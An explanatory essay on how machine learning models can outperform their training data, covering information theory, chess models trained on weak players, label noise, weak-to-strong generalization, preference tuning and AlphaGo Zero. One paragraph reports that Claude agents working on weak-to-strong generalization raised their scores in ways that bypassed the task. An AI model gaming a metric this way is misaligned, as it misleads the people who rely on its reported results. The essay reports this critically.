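# Can machine learning exceed its training data, and can it do so with less data?

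## What does it mean for a model to be better than its training data?

Machine learning is the branch of computing in which a program gets its behaviour from examples. To make a spam filter, for example, engineers give a program many messages that people have already sorted, rather than writing down everything that makes a message spam. The program adjusts itself until its sorting agrees with theirs. The sorted messages are the training data. Training changes the program's parameters, a long list of numbers that determine its output, to reduce the loss, which measures how badly the program predicts the data. The finished program is called a model.

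Language models are trained the same way, on text instead of sorted mail. A language model reads text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words, and learns to predict the next one. After "the cat sat on the" it should give "mat" a high probability and "of" a low one. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, repeats this exercise over a large corpus and produces a base model. It is a form of imitation, because the loss falls when the model continues a text as its author did, whether or not the author was right.

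In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model makes its own attempts, something scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score may come from a verifier, which is anything that checks whether an output is right, such as the rules of a game, a proof checker or a suite of tests for a piece of code. Verifiers are useful because checking an answer is often much easier than producing one, as with a sudoku. Synthetic data consists of examples that a program or a model produces, rather than examples recorded from people or the world. In *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, Li, Sun and Deng (2026) include rewards and attempts that have passed a check in this category, along with text that a model wrote.

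Can a machine learning model perform better than the examples it learned from? And can learning more from less data replace collecting ever more of it, which has been a main route of progress so far? The second question is about sample efficiency, which is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. The answers to both questions depend on what "better" means.

### Four standards

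If a hundred people answer a fifty-question quiz and a model learns only from their answer sheets, the model could be better than its training data in several senses. It might beat the average example or the best single contributor. It might beat all contributors combined, meaning the score the hundred people would get if they pooled what they know. Or it might go beyond anything people have yet produced, by answering a question that nobody has ever answered.

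Contributors combined can know much more than the best single contributor. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give the example of a cryptographer and a lawyer who reason together about whether an algorithmic embargo is legal. The researchers also built an artificial version, a web of invented facts in which one simulated expert knows the first link of a two-step fact and another knows the second. A model that connects the two links has outdone every individual it learned from, though the group could have worked out the same answer by talking.

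Chess makes the standards measurable because players have ratings. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a 50-million-parameter model on Lichess games by players rated up to 1000. The model saw only moves and results as text, without a board, the rules or the players' ratings. When the researchers had it almost always choose its most probable move, it played at a rating of roughly 1450 to 1500 across 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish. This is far above the rating of the best player in its training data, an outcome the researchers call transcendence.

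The model got no further than this. It picks the most probable move, which amounts to taking a vote among the players in the data, so the result is evidence that it matches all contributors combined, in one sense of "combined", but not that it exceeds them. It falls well short of the best play people have produced. Stockfish's weakest tested setting, rated about 1550, should win more often than it loses against the model, and many people on the same site are rated 1900 or higher. Zhang and colleagues claim that the model removes errors, not that it finds novel solutions. The effect also doesn't always appear, since a sister model trained on players rated up to 1500 failed to beat its best contributor.

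The standard of all contributors combined depends on how long the group may think. A thousand weak players voting on a chess move within a minute will play worse than the same players given a week to analyze it. With the rules and unlimited time, they would eventually play perfectly, since chess is a finite game. What the contributors jointly know therefore has no fixed value until someone sets a limit on computation, and the same problem arises in the mathematics of information.

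### What the data processing inequality forbids

Most people's first intuition is that output cannot be better than input. A photocopy never comes out sharper than the original. Information theory has a theorem that resembles this thought, the data processing inequality. Let X be something about the world, Y a body of data that depends on X, and Z a model that a training procedure computes from Y, with no other contact with X. In symbols, X → Y → Z. Then

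I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I, the mutual information, is the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The model holds no more information about the world than its data did.

The proof takes three lines, and Li and colleagues set it out for the case of training. Write the information that Y and Z jointly hold about X in two ways, once starting from Y and once starting from Z:

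I(X; Y) + I(X; Z | Y) = I(X; Z) + I(X; Y | Z)

The vertical bar means "given". Since Z depends on X only through Y, it adds no information about X once Y is known, so the term I(X; Z | Y) is zero. This leaves I(X; Z) = I(X; Y) − I(X; Y | Z). The subtracted term cannot be negative, so I(X; Z) cannot exceed I(X; Y). Training involves many random choices, such as the starting values of the parameters, but the bound still holds because random numbers with no connection to X carry no information about X.

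This rules out new facts about the world. If no document in a corpus records who won a certain village election, or contains anything from which a reader could infer it, a model trained only on that corpus can name the winner only by a lucky guess. It also rules out more precise estimates. If 100 coin tosses give 60 heads, the estimated chance of heads is 60%, give or take about five percentage points. If a computer then draws 10,000 "new" tosses at random from those 100, the textbook formula for 10,000 tosses gives an error of half a point, but the real uncertainty is still about five points. Dale, Rodu and Baiocchi (2026), in *Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge*, prove in general that samples from a distribution built only from the original data add no Fisher information, a measure of how precisely data determine an unknown quantity.

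They accept that synthetic data can be useful. For example, adding rotated copies of photographs can improve an image classifier. They attribute the improvement to a person who already knew that a rotated object is still the same object, and who added that knowledge to the data by choosing rotation.

The inequality is much narrower than the photocopy intuition. It compares the model with the whole dataset, so it doesn't determine whether a model can beat the average example or the best single contributor, since each is only part of that dataset. It also applies to information, measured in bits, and not to scores. For example, a hundred quiz sheets may together contain nearly all the right answers even though every sheet scores badly.

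The theorem also doesn't account for computation. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, so by the theorem's measure, someone who knows the rules has zero bits of uncertainty about that move, even though finding it takes computation. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) note in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that the rules fit into a few hundred bytes, and that a short program could derive perfect play from them by following every line to its end, in a time that grows exponentially with the size of the board. AlphaZero, which learned chess from the rules and from games against itself, ended up with tens of millions of parameters. The classical theory has no good account of what those parameters contain, since by its measure there was almost nothing to learn.

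Verifiers open a further gap. The theorem assumes that the model's only contact with X is through Y, and a verifier breaks that assumption. If S stands for the verifier's answers, Li and colleagues show that the ceiling rises to

I(X; Y) + I(X; S | Y)

where the second term is whatever the answers reveal about X that the data did not already imply. A single pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit, but a training run can collect a great many verdicts.

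The formula partly hides a difference between verifiers. A laboratory measurement adds information about the world, whereas a proof checker's verdicts all follow from the axioms, so they add nothing for someone who already has the axioms and unlimited time. But the checker does supply the result of a completed calculation, and for a model that learned from ordinary text and cannot do the whole calculation itself, that result is as new as a measurement. Stating this precisely requires a definition of information that accounts for the learner's limits.

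### Information for a learner with limited computation

Finzi and colleagues propose such a definition. Imagine sending a dataset to a friend as cheaply as possible. First you send a program that predicts the data, then the corrections needed wherever its predictions fall short. A longer program costs more to send but may save on corrections. Now add a time limit T, so that only programs that run within T steps are allowed. Among these, let P* be the one that makes the total as small as possible:

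|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

In this formula, X is the dataset, |P| is the length of the program in bits, and the other term is the expected length of the corrections. The length of P* is the dataset's epiplexity, the amount of structure that a learner with that much computation can extract. The expected length of the corrections to P* is the dataset's time-bounded entropy, the amount of information that looks random to such a learner. A page of coin tosses has high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because "heads or tails, equally likely" is a very short program. A page of repeated As has little of either.

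Nobody can search through all programs, so the researchers estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. The simpler of their two methods uses the area between the loss curve and its final level as the estimate. If the loss drops at once or never drops, the data contains little that the network can learn. A long, sustained fall means that the network learned a lot.

Their clearest demonstration uses elementary cellular automata. Each automaton is a row of black or white cells, and every cell updates according to its own colour and those of its two neighbours. There are eight possible neighbourhoods, so eight bits specify the whole rule. The researchers trained language models to predict, from a starting row of 64 cells, how the row would look 48 steps later. Under rule 15, which produces a repeating pattern, the loss quickly fell to its minimum. Under rule 30, the models made no progress,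 as if the output were noise. Under rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly as the researchers used more computation, and the estimated epiplexity was high. All three rules are the same length and take the same amount of computation to run. In each case the starting row completely determines the final row, so the classical measure does not distinguish between the rules.

Although rule 54 is only eight bits long, a model can learn a catalogue of the small patterns that travel along the row and the regular ways they collide. A model without enough computation to run every step can use this catalogue to predict the outcome. A second experiment, in which some models could write out intermediate rows before the final one, supports this reading. Past a certain amount of computation, these models suddenly did better and the estimated epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because they had found the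 bare rule and were simply running it. With less computation, the models had used the richer structure as a substitute for running every step. AlphaZero's millions of parameters can be understood in the same way, as a substitute for a search that no computer could finish.

All of this is consistent with the data processing inequality, which is a theorem about a different quantity, mutual information. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) points to an earlier measure of observer-dependent information, predictive V-information, under which computation can also create usable information. Finzi and colleagues object that this measure captures only the unpredictable part of the information and leaves out the structure. Their proofs go less far than their experiments. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, they prove that datasets of growing epiplexity exist, but the guaranteed growth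 is only logarithmic in the size of the data, which they call very modest.

Epiplexity is promising but unfinished as a practical guide. Estimated epiplexity rose when the researchers trained models on chess records that placed the final board before the moves, an order that is harder to predict. After further training, those models judged positions more accurately than models that had seen the moves first, but the two did about equally well on chess puzzles. High epiplexity means that a model has learned a lot of structure, but not necessarily the structure a given task needs. The estimates are also awkward to use during training because, as *Compositional Objectives* (2026) observes, they provide no low-compute signal for each batch of data.

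A model can in principle go beyond anything people have yet produced when the answer already follows from what is known, as in games, mathematics and much of programming, but working it out takes computation. If the answer depends on a fact nobody has recorded, the model needs new information from the world.

### Exceeding the data and needing less of it

Exceeding the training data and learning from little data are separate achievements. Someone who can recite a poem after hearing it once learns very efficiently, but the recitation is no better than the poem. The chess model, by contrast, beat every player it learned from, but Zhang and colleagues drew its training games from a database of about a billion games, more than any person could play in a lifetime.

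Training on no human data is different from training on little data. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) trained two models from random starting values. One wrote small computer programs, and the other learned to predict the bytes those programs put out. The training budget was 34.36 billion one-byte tokens, about as many characters as 70,000 novels. The predicting model never trained on natural data, although the researchers did use its loss on web text and DNA to choose some training settings. As they spent more computation, it got steadily better at predicting real text, images and audio. They hypothesize that it learned general regularities that recur in many kinds of data, such as copying and recursion, rather than particular facts. It could not learn the capital of France this way, for example.

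## How can a model that only imitates people outperform them?

Pretraining teaches a base model to imitate people, including their mistakes. If a third of writers misspell a word, the model with the lowest loss misspells it a third of the time. Pretraining doesn't reward a model for being better than the people who wrote the data, yet Zhang and colleagues trained a chess model that played hundreds of rating points above the best player it learned from. This is mostly explained by how people sample answers from a model after training.

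### Why a perfect copy cannot beat its best source

Suppose that k people produce the training data. Zhang and colleagues call them experts, however badly they play. For an input x, such as a chess position, expert i picks output y, such as a move, with probability fᵢ(y|x). A reward scores each output, and R(f) is the average reward that someone playing according to f earns on a set of test inputs. Each training example comes from one expert, picked at random with equal chances. Given unlimited data, the model with the lowest possible loss reproduces the average of the experts:

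f̂(y|x) = (1/k) Σᵢ fᵢ(y|x)

Transcendence means that the model earns more than the best expert does:

R(f̂) > maxᵢ R(fᵢ)

Now let the model pick each output exactly as often as its learned probability dictates. This amounts to choosing an expert at random for every move and copying that expert. The model's average reward is therefore the average of the experts' rewards, and an average cannot exceed its largest term:

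R(f̂) = (1/k) Σᵢ R(fᵢ) ≤ maxᵢ R(fᵢ)

If three players find the right move in 30%, 40% and 50% of positions, a model that imitates all three perfectly finds it in 40%, less often than the best player.

The proof assumes that the model uses its learned probabilities unchanged and that, for any given input, every expert is equally likely to have supplied the example. Dropping either assumption makes transcendence possible.

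### Lowering the temperature

In practice, people often lower the model's temperature, τ. This setting changes each probability p to

p^(1/τ) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/τ)

where the sum runs over all possible outputs, so that the new probabilities add up to one. At τ = 1 nothing changes. At τ = 0.1 the formula raises every probability to the tenth power, which widens the gaps between them. As τ approaches zero, the model always picks its most probable output.

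For example, two chess players might face the same position. Each finds the good move 40% of the time, but the first otherwise makes a bad capture and the second a pointless retreat. A model trained equally on both assigns 40% probability to the good move and 30% to each error. At temperature τ = 0.1, the good move rises to about 90%, because 0.4¹⁰ is nearly eighteen times as large as 0.3¹⁰. The improvement comes from combining the players, since each makes their own error more often than the good move. A model trained only on the first player would find the good move about 2% of the time at the same temperature.

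Zhang and colleagues call this a majority vote, though the good move only needs more votes than any single alternative. An ensemble, which averages the predictions of several separately trained models, benefits in a similar way. Zhang and colleagues show that a low enough temperature produces transcendence if and only if a model that always picks its most probable output would beat the best expert. Their proofs use a slightly different temperature formula, but both formulas converge to always picking the most probable output as τ approaches zero.

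The vote also works with a single expert. Suppose the expert chooses at random 90% of the time and plays the best move the rest of the time. The random moves are spread over all the legal options, so the best move is still the most probable, and a perfect imitator at a low temperature always plays it. In effect, the model samples the expert's decision many times and keeps the most frequent move.

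Voting makes matters worse when people share an error. Suppose both players often choose the same bad capture, so that the model gives it 45%, the good move 40% and the retreat 15%. At τ = 0.1, the good move falls to about 24% while the capture rises to about 76%. Lowering the temperature further pushes the good move towards zero. The players still have the same 40% chance of choosing the good move as before, but more of their errors now fall on the same bad move.

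### What the chess models did

Besides the model capped at 1000, Zhang and colleagues trained two others of the same size, capped at 1300 and 1500, and tried temperatures from 0.001 to 1.5. At 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 played at a rating of around 1500. They surpassed the players in their data only at low temperatures, as the proof predicts. The model capped at 1500 did not surpass its players.

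Weak players often play reasonably until one blunder decides the game, so removing blunders should help a lot in a few positions and very little elsewhere. To check this, the researchers took 100 games that the model capped at 1000 had played against Stockfish. They compared each move with 100 moves sampled from the same model at temperature 1, and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each. Lowering the temperature raised that chance from 37.8% to 40.0% on average, and by more than five points in some positions. As expected, much of the gain came from a small number of positions. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%.

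The researchers attribute the third model's failure to a lack of variety in its data. They suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that a player rated 1500 does not play like a player rated 2000 who makes random mistakes. In positions that came up more than 100 times in a million sampled games, players' moves became less varied as the rating cap rose.

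This fits the explanation but does not establish it. Most midgame positions occur only once in the data, so the measure leaves them out. Stronger players' moves may also vary less simply because they agree on good moves, which would not show whether they make the same errors. A small model playing without seeing the board may also be unable to pass a certain rating, whatever games it learns from. The two successful models ended up near the same rating although the rating caps on their training games were 300 points apart.

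Lower temperatures also improved the scores of language models with up to seven billion parameters on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test. This is weaker evidence of transcendence, because nobody knows how the individual people who wrote the models' training text would have scored. Zhang and colleagues interpret this gain, like the one in chess, as the removal of errors rather than evidence of novel solutions.

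An earlier system called Decision Transformer used a different method. Its training data recorded how well each sequence of actions had turned out, so users could ask the trained model for a better result than any in the data. The chess models had no information about the players' ratings.

### How wrong the data can be

Researchers cannot control how often real chess players err, or whether they make the same mistakes. Abreu and colleagues controlled both by simulating experts on an invented world of about 25,000 people, places and other entities, connected by 54,500 facts. They gave each expert the correct version of a fixed share of the facts and corrupted the rest at random, replacing a person with another person or a country with another country. Then they trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on ten million paragraphs written by these simulated experts.

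When the model imitated 100 experts who each had only 20% of the facts right, it answered over 80% of questions correctly at temperature zero, but only close to 20% at temperature 1. For a typical fact, about 20 experts give the right name, while the other 80 give many different wrong ones. Abreu and colleagues use the term "skill denoising" for this way of exceeding the data.

Researchers had found the same tolerance for errors in image recognition years earlier. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues took MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and added 100 randomly labelled examples for each correctly labelled one. A random label is right one time in ten, so of every 101 images of a given digit, about 11 had the right label and about 10 had each of the nine wrong ones. A convolutional network, a standard type of image classifier, trained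 on this data identified 91% of new digits correctly.

The researchers then made the errors less random by shifting the wrong labels towards particular digits, with 20 noisy labels for each clean one. Accuracy held up until the most common wrong label became almost as frequent as the right one, which is where a vote would start to fail.

If a classifier's training labels contain random errors spread evenly over the wrong classes, the right label remains the most common as long as the share of wrong labels is below (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of classes. For ten digits, this threshold is 90%. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) later proved in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* that below this threshold, certain neural networks approach the best possible accuracy as the amount of data grows without limit.

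A model can do much better than very noisy training data, but it needs far more of that data to do so. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, Rolnick and colleagues needed 2,000 clean labels when there were ten random labels for each clean one, and 10,000 when there were 50. The total number of examples, including those with random labels, rose from 22,000 to 510,000.

### When people know different things

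Random errors are an easy case because a majority vote tends to cancel them out. But people who know little about a subject often share the same misconception, and a vote would then choose it. However, people also tend to write more about subjects they understand, so those who understand a subject contribute more of the training data on it. A model can benefit from this without any change in its sampling temperature.

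Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 10% of the time in the other's. Tested on both fields equally, each scores 50%. If 95% of the text on each field comes from its specialist, a model trained on that text that samples normally is right 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 10% = 86% of the time. Abreu and colleagues call this skill selection. For two experts, they prove that a model can outperform both this way only if the expert who writes more on a question is, on the whole, the one who answers it better.

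Their experiment divided the invented facts into 5,000 clusters and gave each simulated expert accurate knowledge of some of them. No expert had more than a tenth of the facts right, and in one version each had only a hundredth. When there were enough experts and each wrote mostly about familiar clusters, the model's accuracy came close to 100%. Its accuracy fell when the experts wrote more about things they did not know, as people on the internet often do.

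Two-step questions, such as which award a film's screenwriter won, are harder still when one expert knows who wrote the film and another knows which award the writer won. Abreu and colleagues call success on such questions skill generalization. They trained a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on single facts and on 80,000 two-step facts for which one expert knew both steps. They then tested it on two-step questions for which each step came from a different expert.

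The model got 34% right, compared with 20% for a baseline that guesses a common answer of the right type. Rephrasing the single facts in more varied ways raised this to 37%. The model answered questions about single facts almost perfectly, so its difficulty was in connecting them. The researchers then trained it to write down the intermediate name, here the screenwriter's, before answering. This split a question that nobody could answer into two that somebody could, and accuracy rose above 60%.

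Abreu and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why a model might learn to combine facts. They argue that training favours simple solutions. Combining single facts takes less storage than memorizing every two-step fact separately once the two-step examples outnumber the single facts by enough to offset the storage needed for combining. Their experiment had 80,000 two-step examples and about 54,500 single facts. Unless combining takes a lot of extra storage, the argument predicts that the model will combine facts reliably, so it explains the result only in part.

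### Students that outperform their teachers

A single teacher with systematic errors poses a harder problem, because it repeats the same errors and a vote among its answers can't remove them. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied this case at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* to find out whether people could supervise models more capable than themselves.

The researchers trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, errors included. They then trained a much larger pretrained model on those labels. This is a form of distillation, which means training one model to reproduce the outputs of another, except that here the student is more capable than the teacher. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct answers, which gave a ceiling. Their measure is the performance gap recovered:

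PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 75%, the student has recovered half the gap.

On language tasks such as judging the sentiment of a text, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when it learned from a teacher at the level of GPT-2. On chess puzzles, the share recovered ranged from almost nothing with the smallest teachers to over 40% when teacher and student were close in size. Students predicting which chatbot answers people prefer usually recovered only about 10%.

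Burns and colleagues attribute the gains to what the student learned in pretraining. A model that can already write complicated code has probably learned a lot about whether code works as intended, and the teacher's labels mostly indicate which of its abilities to use. The student outperformed those labels, but it may not have exceeded all its training data, because its pretraining text contained a great deal of human-level work. The researchers warn that eliciting abilities beyond the human level could be harder for this reason.

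The students agreed with their teachers on more examples than the teachers got right, so they must also have copied some of the teachers' errors. Larger students copied fewer errors. When the gap between teacher and student was largest on language tasks, adding a loss term that strengthened the student's confidence in its own answers raised the median recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%. No method that Burns and colleagues tried worked on every kind of task.

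With unlimited labels from the teacher, the student should end up imitating it perfectly and so be no better than the teacher. More data can therefore make the student worse. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyses this effect in linear regression. A student that learns from m labelled examples can adjust its parameters in only m independent directions, so when m is small enough it cannot reproduce the teacher exactly. The paper also cites experiments on distilling language models in which adding teacher-labelled examples eventually eliminated the student's advantage.

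*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, the student beats the teacher by at least the amount by which they disagree. The student has to disagree with the teacher somewhere to improve on it. According to research reviewed in *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), students inherit a teacher's errors where the two represent the data in the same way and reduce them elsewhere, so the most accurate teacher is not always the most useful.

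Discarding doubtful labels seems to help more than careful timing. *Trust Functions* (2026) estimates which of the teacher's labels are reliable and trains the student only on those. Students trained this way matched, and sometimes exceeded, models trained on correct answers in tests of world knowledge, quantitative reasoning and strategy games. Using each student to teach the next brought further gains. The filter works much like a verifier, so the student no longer depends on imitation alone.

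In another experiment, in 2026, the AI company Anthropic had two researchers spend seven days improving four promising methods, using a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion. They recovered 23% of the gap. Copies of Anthropic's model Claude then worked on the problem as autonomous agents for five more days, for about $18,000, and recovered 97%. But a technical report from Anthropic describes agents raising their scores in ways that bypassed the task, and The Decoder reports that the gains vanished in production. The 97% recovery on one pair of small models is therefore weak evidence of how well the method would work elsewhere.

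### Learning from the difference between two weak answers

A weak answer can also help train a model when it is paired with a weaker one. Preference tuning trains a model on pairs of answers to the same question, making the better answer more probable relative to the worse. It is related to reinforcement learning, but the answers exist before training starts. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that the difference in quality within a pair can improve a model even when both answers are worse than its own.

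In one experiment, researchers collected pairs of answers from models weaker than Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available model with eight billion parameters. Training Llama to imitate the better answer in each pair lowered its average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1. Preference tuning it on the same pairs instead raised the score slightly, to 64.5.

Geng and colleagues showed the mechanism more clearly with a deliberately silly experiment. They started with a smaller Llama model that put about six bold section headings in each response. Training it to imitate responses with three headings lowered the number to 4.4. Training it to prefer three headings over two raised the number to 81, with almost every word turned into a heading. Reversing the preference cut the number to about one, and training on pairs with equal numbers of headings changed almost nothing. When three headings were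 preferred over two, the model learned to add more headings, and it went far past every example it saw because the pairs didn't indicate where to stop.

The main test used Tülu 3, an open language model whose developers had built their preference data with much larger models, including GPT-4o as a judge of quality. Geng and colleagues started from the version before preference tuning, which averaged 57.2 on eleven benchmarks. They replaced the original preference data with pairs of answers from two small models of the same family, and treated the answer from the larger of the two as the better one.

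| Preferred answers over rejected answers | Average score of the model that wrote the preferred answers | Student's average score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | several models, many much larger | 63.0 |

The best of these pairings matched the original recipe, but some of its gain could have come from a teacher that was stronger than the student. Qwen 2.5 3B is slightly better than the student on average and twice as good on a benchmark of competition mathematics. The smallest pair gives cleaner evidence for the hypothesis on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Its two Qwen models score 66.2 and 39.2. The student started above both, at 76.0, and reached 79.8.

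*From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) extends the approach to pairs of models from several families, including some that specialize in reasoning or search. It first checks that the students score higher than both models in each pair.

Training a student model on pairs of better and worse answers does not always improve it. When Geng and colleagues paired answers from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model with answers from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter versions, training made the student worse. They suspect this happened because both answers were far better than the student's own. Preference tuning sometimes makes both answers in a pair less probable, and here that meant suppressing good behaviour.

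The paper explains why the method can work by analyzing logistic regression, a simple classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary. An arrow at right angles to the boundary represents each classifier, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between its arrow and the ideal one. Let α be the cosine of that angle, so that a perfect classifier has α = 1 and one that guesses at random has α = 0. Suppose the student has α₀ = 0.8, which makes it right about 80% of the time. The better teacher has α_c = 0.3 and is right about 60% of the time, while the worse has α_r = 0.1 and is right about 53% of the time.

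Imitating either teacher would usually pull the student's arrow away from the ideal. But subtracting the worse teacher's arrow from the better one's leaves an arrow with a component of 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 in the ideal direction, and this component is positive however bad the two teachers are. The rest of that arrow comes from the teachers' errors. The student improves if

(α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) > α₀N

where N measures how far those errors line up with the student's own. In the example, the left side is 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.072. It shrinks as the student approaches perfection, so a very good student has little to gain.

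In a space with many dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always close to perpendicular, so N is close to zero and nearly any pair of unequal teachers can help. The assumption that the directions are unrelated fits language models less well, because many of them learn from overlapping text and may share errors. Even in the simple case, training has to stop in time, because the teachers' errors gradually build up in the student.

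## How did game-playing systems surpass human play, and how much data did that take?

Voting and selection can make a model better than every person it imitates, but only by recombining what those people already know. To play better than anyone ever has, a program needs moves that nobody has supplied. It can find them in board games because the rules let it play out the consequences of a move before choosing it. Between 2015 and 2018, the AI company DeepMind built a series of programs that looked ahead this way to produce their own training data.

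DeepMind started with Go, in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. A typical position allows about 250 moves and a typical game lasts about 150 moves, so there are roughly 250¹⁵⁰ possible sequences, a number with 360 digits. No computer can search them all, so a program has to guess which moves are worth considering and who is ahead in positions far from the end of the game.

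### AlphaGo's use of human games

AlphaGo used neural networks to make both guesses. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) first trained a network to predict human moves, using 30 million positions from about 160,000 games on the KGS Go server. It chose the same move as the human player in 57% of new positions. The researchers then had the network play against earlier versions of itself and trained it to make the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. The improved network beat the original in more than 80% of games.

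Human games worked less well for the second network, which had to predict the winner from a single position. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone but share the same result, so the network memorized the results of individual games. Its error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. The researchers therefore generated 30 million self-play games and took only one position from each. The error on new positions fell to 0.234, almost the same as on the training ones. Even the version of AlphaGo that learned from human games used nearly 200 times as many of its own.

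The finished program combined both networks with a search and beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015. A later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016. The search worked better with candidate moves from the network that imitated people than with moves from the stronger network trained by self-play. Silver and colleagues suspect this is because people choose a variety of promising moves, while self-play had concentrated the network's choices on a single best one.

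### The AlphaGo Zero loop

The next program, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. Silver and Hassabis (2017) explain in *AlphaGo Zero* that human knowledge can be too expensive, too unreliable or unavailable. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues add in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that even reliable human data may limit what a system can achieve.

AlphaGo Zero has a single neural network whose parameters θ start out random. Given a position s, the network produces a list p of probabilities, one for each possible move, and a forecast v of the result for the player about to move, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

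Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations, a procedure known as Monte Carlo tree search. Each simulation starts from the current position and repeatedly follows the move a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + k P(s, a) √(Σᵦ N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q is the average forecast for the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move, P is the probability the network gave the move, and N is the number of times simulations have tried it. The sum is the total number of tries for all moves b from that position, and k is a constant. The second part of the formula is a bonus that is larger for moves the network gave a higher probability, and it shrinks as simulations try the move. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search adds the forecast to the averages of all the moves that led there.

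Suppose the network gives move A 70% and move B 30%, but the positions after A look bad, with an average forecast of −0.2, and those after B look good, averaging +0.3. Early simulations mostly try A. As those tries mount up, A's bonus shrinks and B's higher average starts to count for more. With k = 1.5, the search would try A about 80 times and B about 1,520 times. The program turns these counts into a new list of probabilities, π, with 5% for A and 95% for B.

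The search improves on the network's first guess for several reasons. A threat that is hard to see in advance is often obvious once it has succeeded, so the network evaluates later positions more accurately than earlier ones. Averaging many forecasts also cancels some of their errors, as voting does among imitated players. When a simulation reaches the end of a game, the search uses the exact result under the rules instead of a forecast.

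The program plays the whole game against itself in this way, choosing each move according to π. At the end, the rules determine the winner, so each position in the game has a result z, which is +1 if the player about to move went on to win and −1 otherwise. Training then adjusts the network to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalizes wrong forecasts. If the player won and the network had forecast v = 0.2, this term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64.

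The second term penalizes the network for giving low probability to moves that received high probability from the search. The notation πᵀ log p means multiplying each move's search probability by the logarithm of the network's probability for that move, then adding the results. In the example, the term is −(0.05 × log 0.7 + 0.95 × log 0.3), or about 1.16. It would fall to about 0.20, its lowest possible value here, if the network by itself gave A 5% and B 95%.

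The third term is the sum of the squares of all the parameters, multiplied by c, which is 0.0001. It discourages large parameters, which helps keep the network from memorizing particular games.

After training, the network's first guess is closer to what previously took 1,600 simulations to find. The next search starts from this better guess and finds even stronger moves, which become the next training targets.

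Even after the longest training run, which took 40 days, the network played far better with search than without it. It was rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 without, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

These targets are much more informative than the result of a game because the search gives a separate recommendation for every position. It is hard to tell from a win which of the player's moves deserved the credit. In *Building AlphaGo from scratch*, Dwarkesh contrasts training on these targets with simple reinforcement learning on language models, which has to work out which of more than 100,000 tokens produced a right answer.

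A program that learns only from itself could keep playing the same few games. To avoid this, AlphaGo Zero chose each of its first 30 moves at random, in proportion to how often its search had tried each option, instead of always playing the most-tried move. It also added random noise to the network's move probabilities at the start of each search. A new version of the network was used to generate games only if it won more than 55% of a 400-game match against the current best version.

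### What happened without human games

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero surpassed the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol. After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, it beat that version 100–0. It ran on one machine with four of Google's specialized AI chips, while the earlier version used 48.

To test the value of human games directly, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's on human games from KGS. It predicted professional players' moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did after three days of self-play, getting 54.3% right against 49.0%. It also played better at first, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within the first 24 hours of training.

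One network was trained to predict the moves people made, and the other to predict the moves selected by a search. Where people tend to choose an inferior move, a network that imitates them well will predict that move correctly but play worse as a result. The human games came from amateurs, however, so the experiment does not establish how a network trained on an equally large collection of professional games would have played. The paper is also inconsistent about which network was better at predicting the winners of professional games. According to the text, it was the one trained on human games, but in the table the other network has the lower error, 0.177 against 0.207.

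AlphaGo Zero discovered many of the corner sequences that professionals use through self-play, and later found variations that were previously unknown. It mastered "ladders", chains of forced captures that can run across the whole board, only late in its training, although human beginners learn them early.

A second version, with a larger network and 40 days of training, won 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 in online games. Master used the same algorithm but started from human games and relied on some human-designed features. The match is therefore good evidence that human data was not necessary for play at the highest level, but weaker evidence that it hurt Master's play, because the two programs differed in other ways too.

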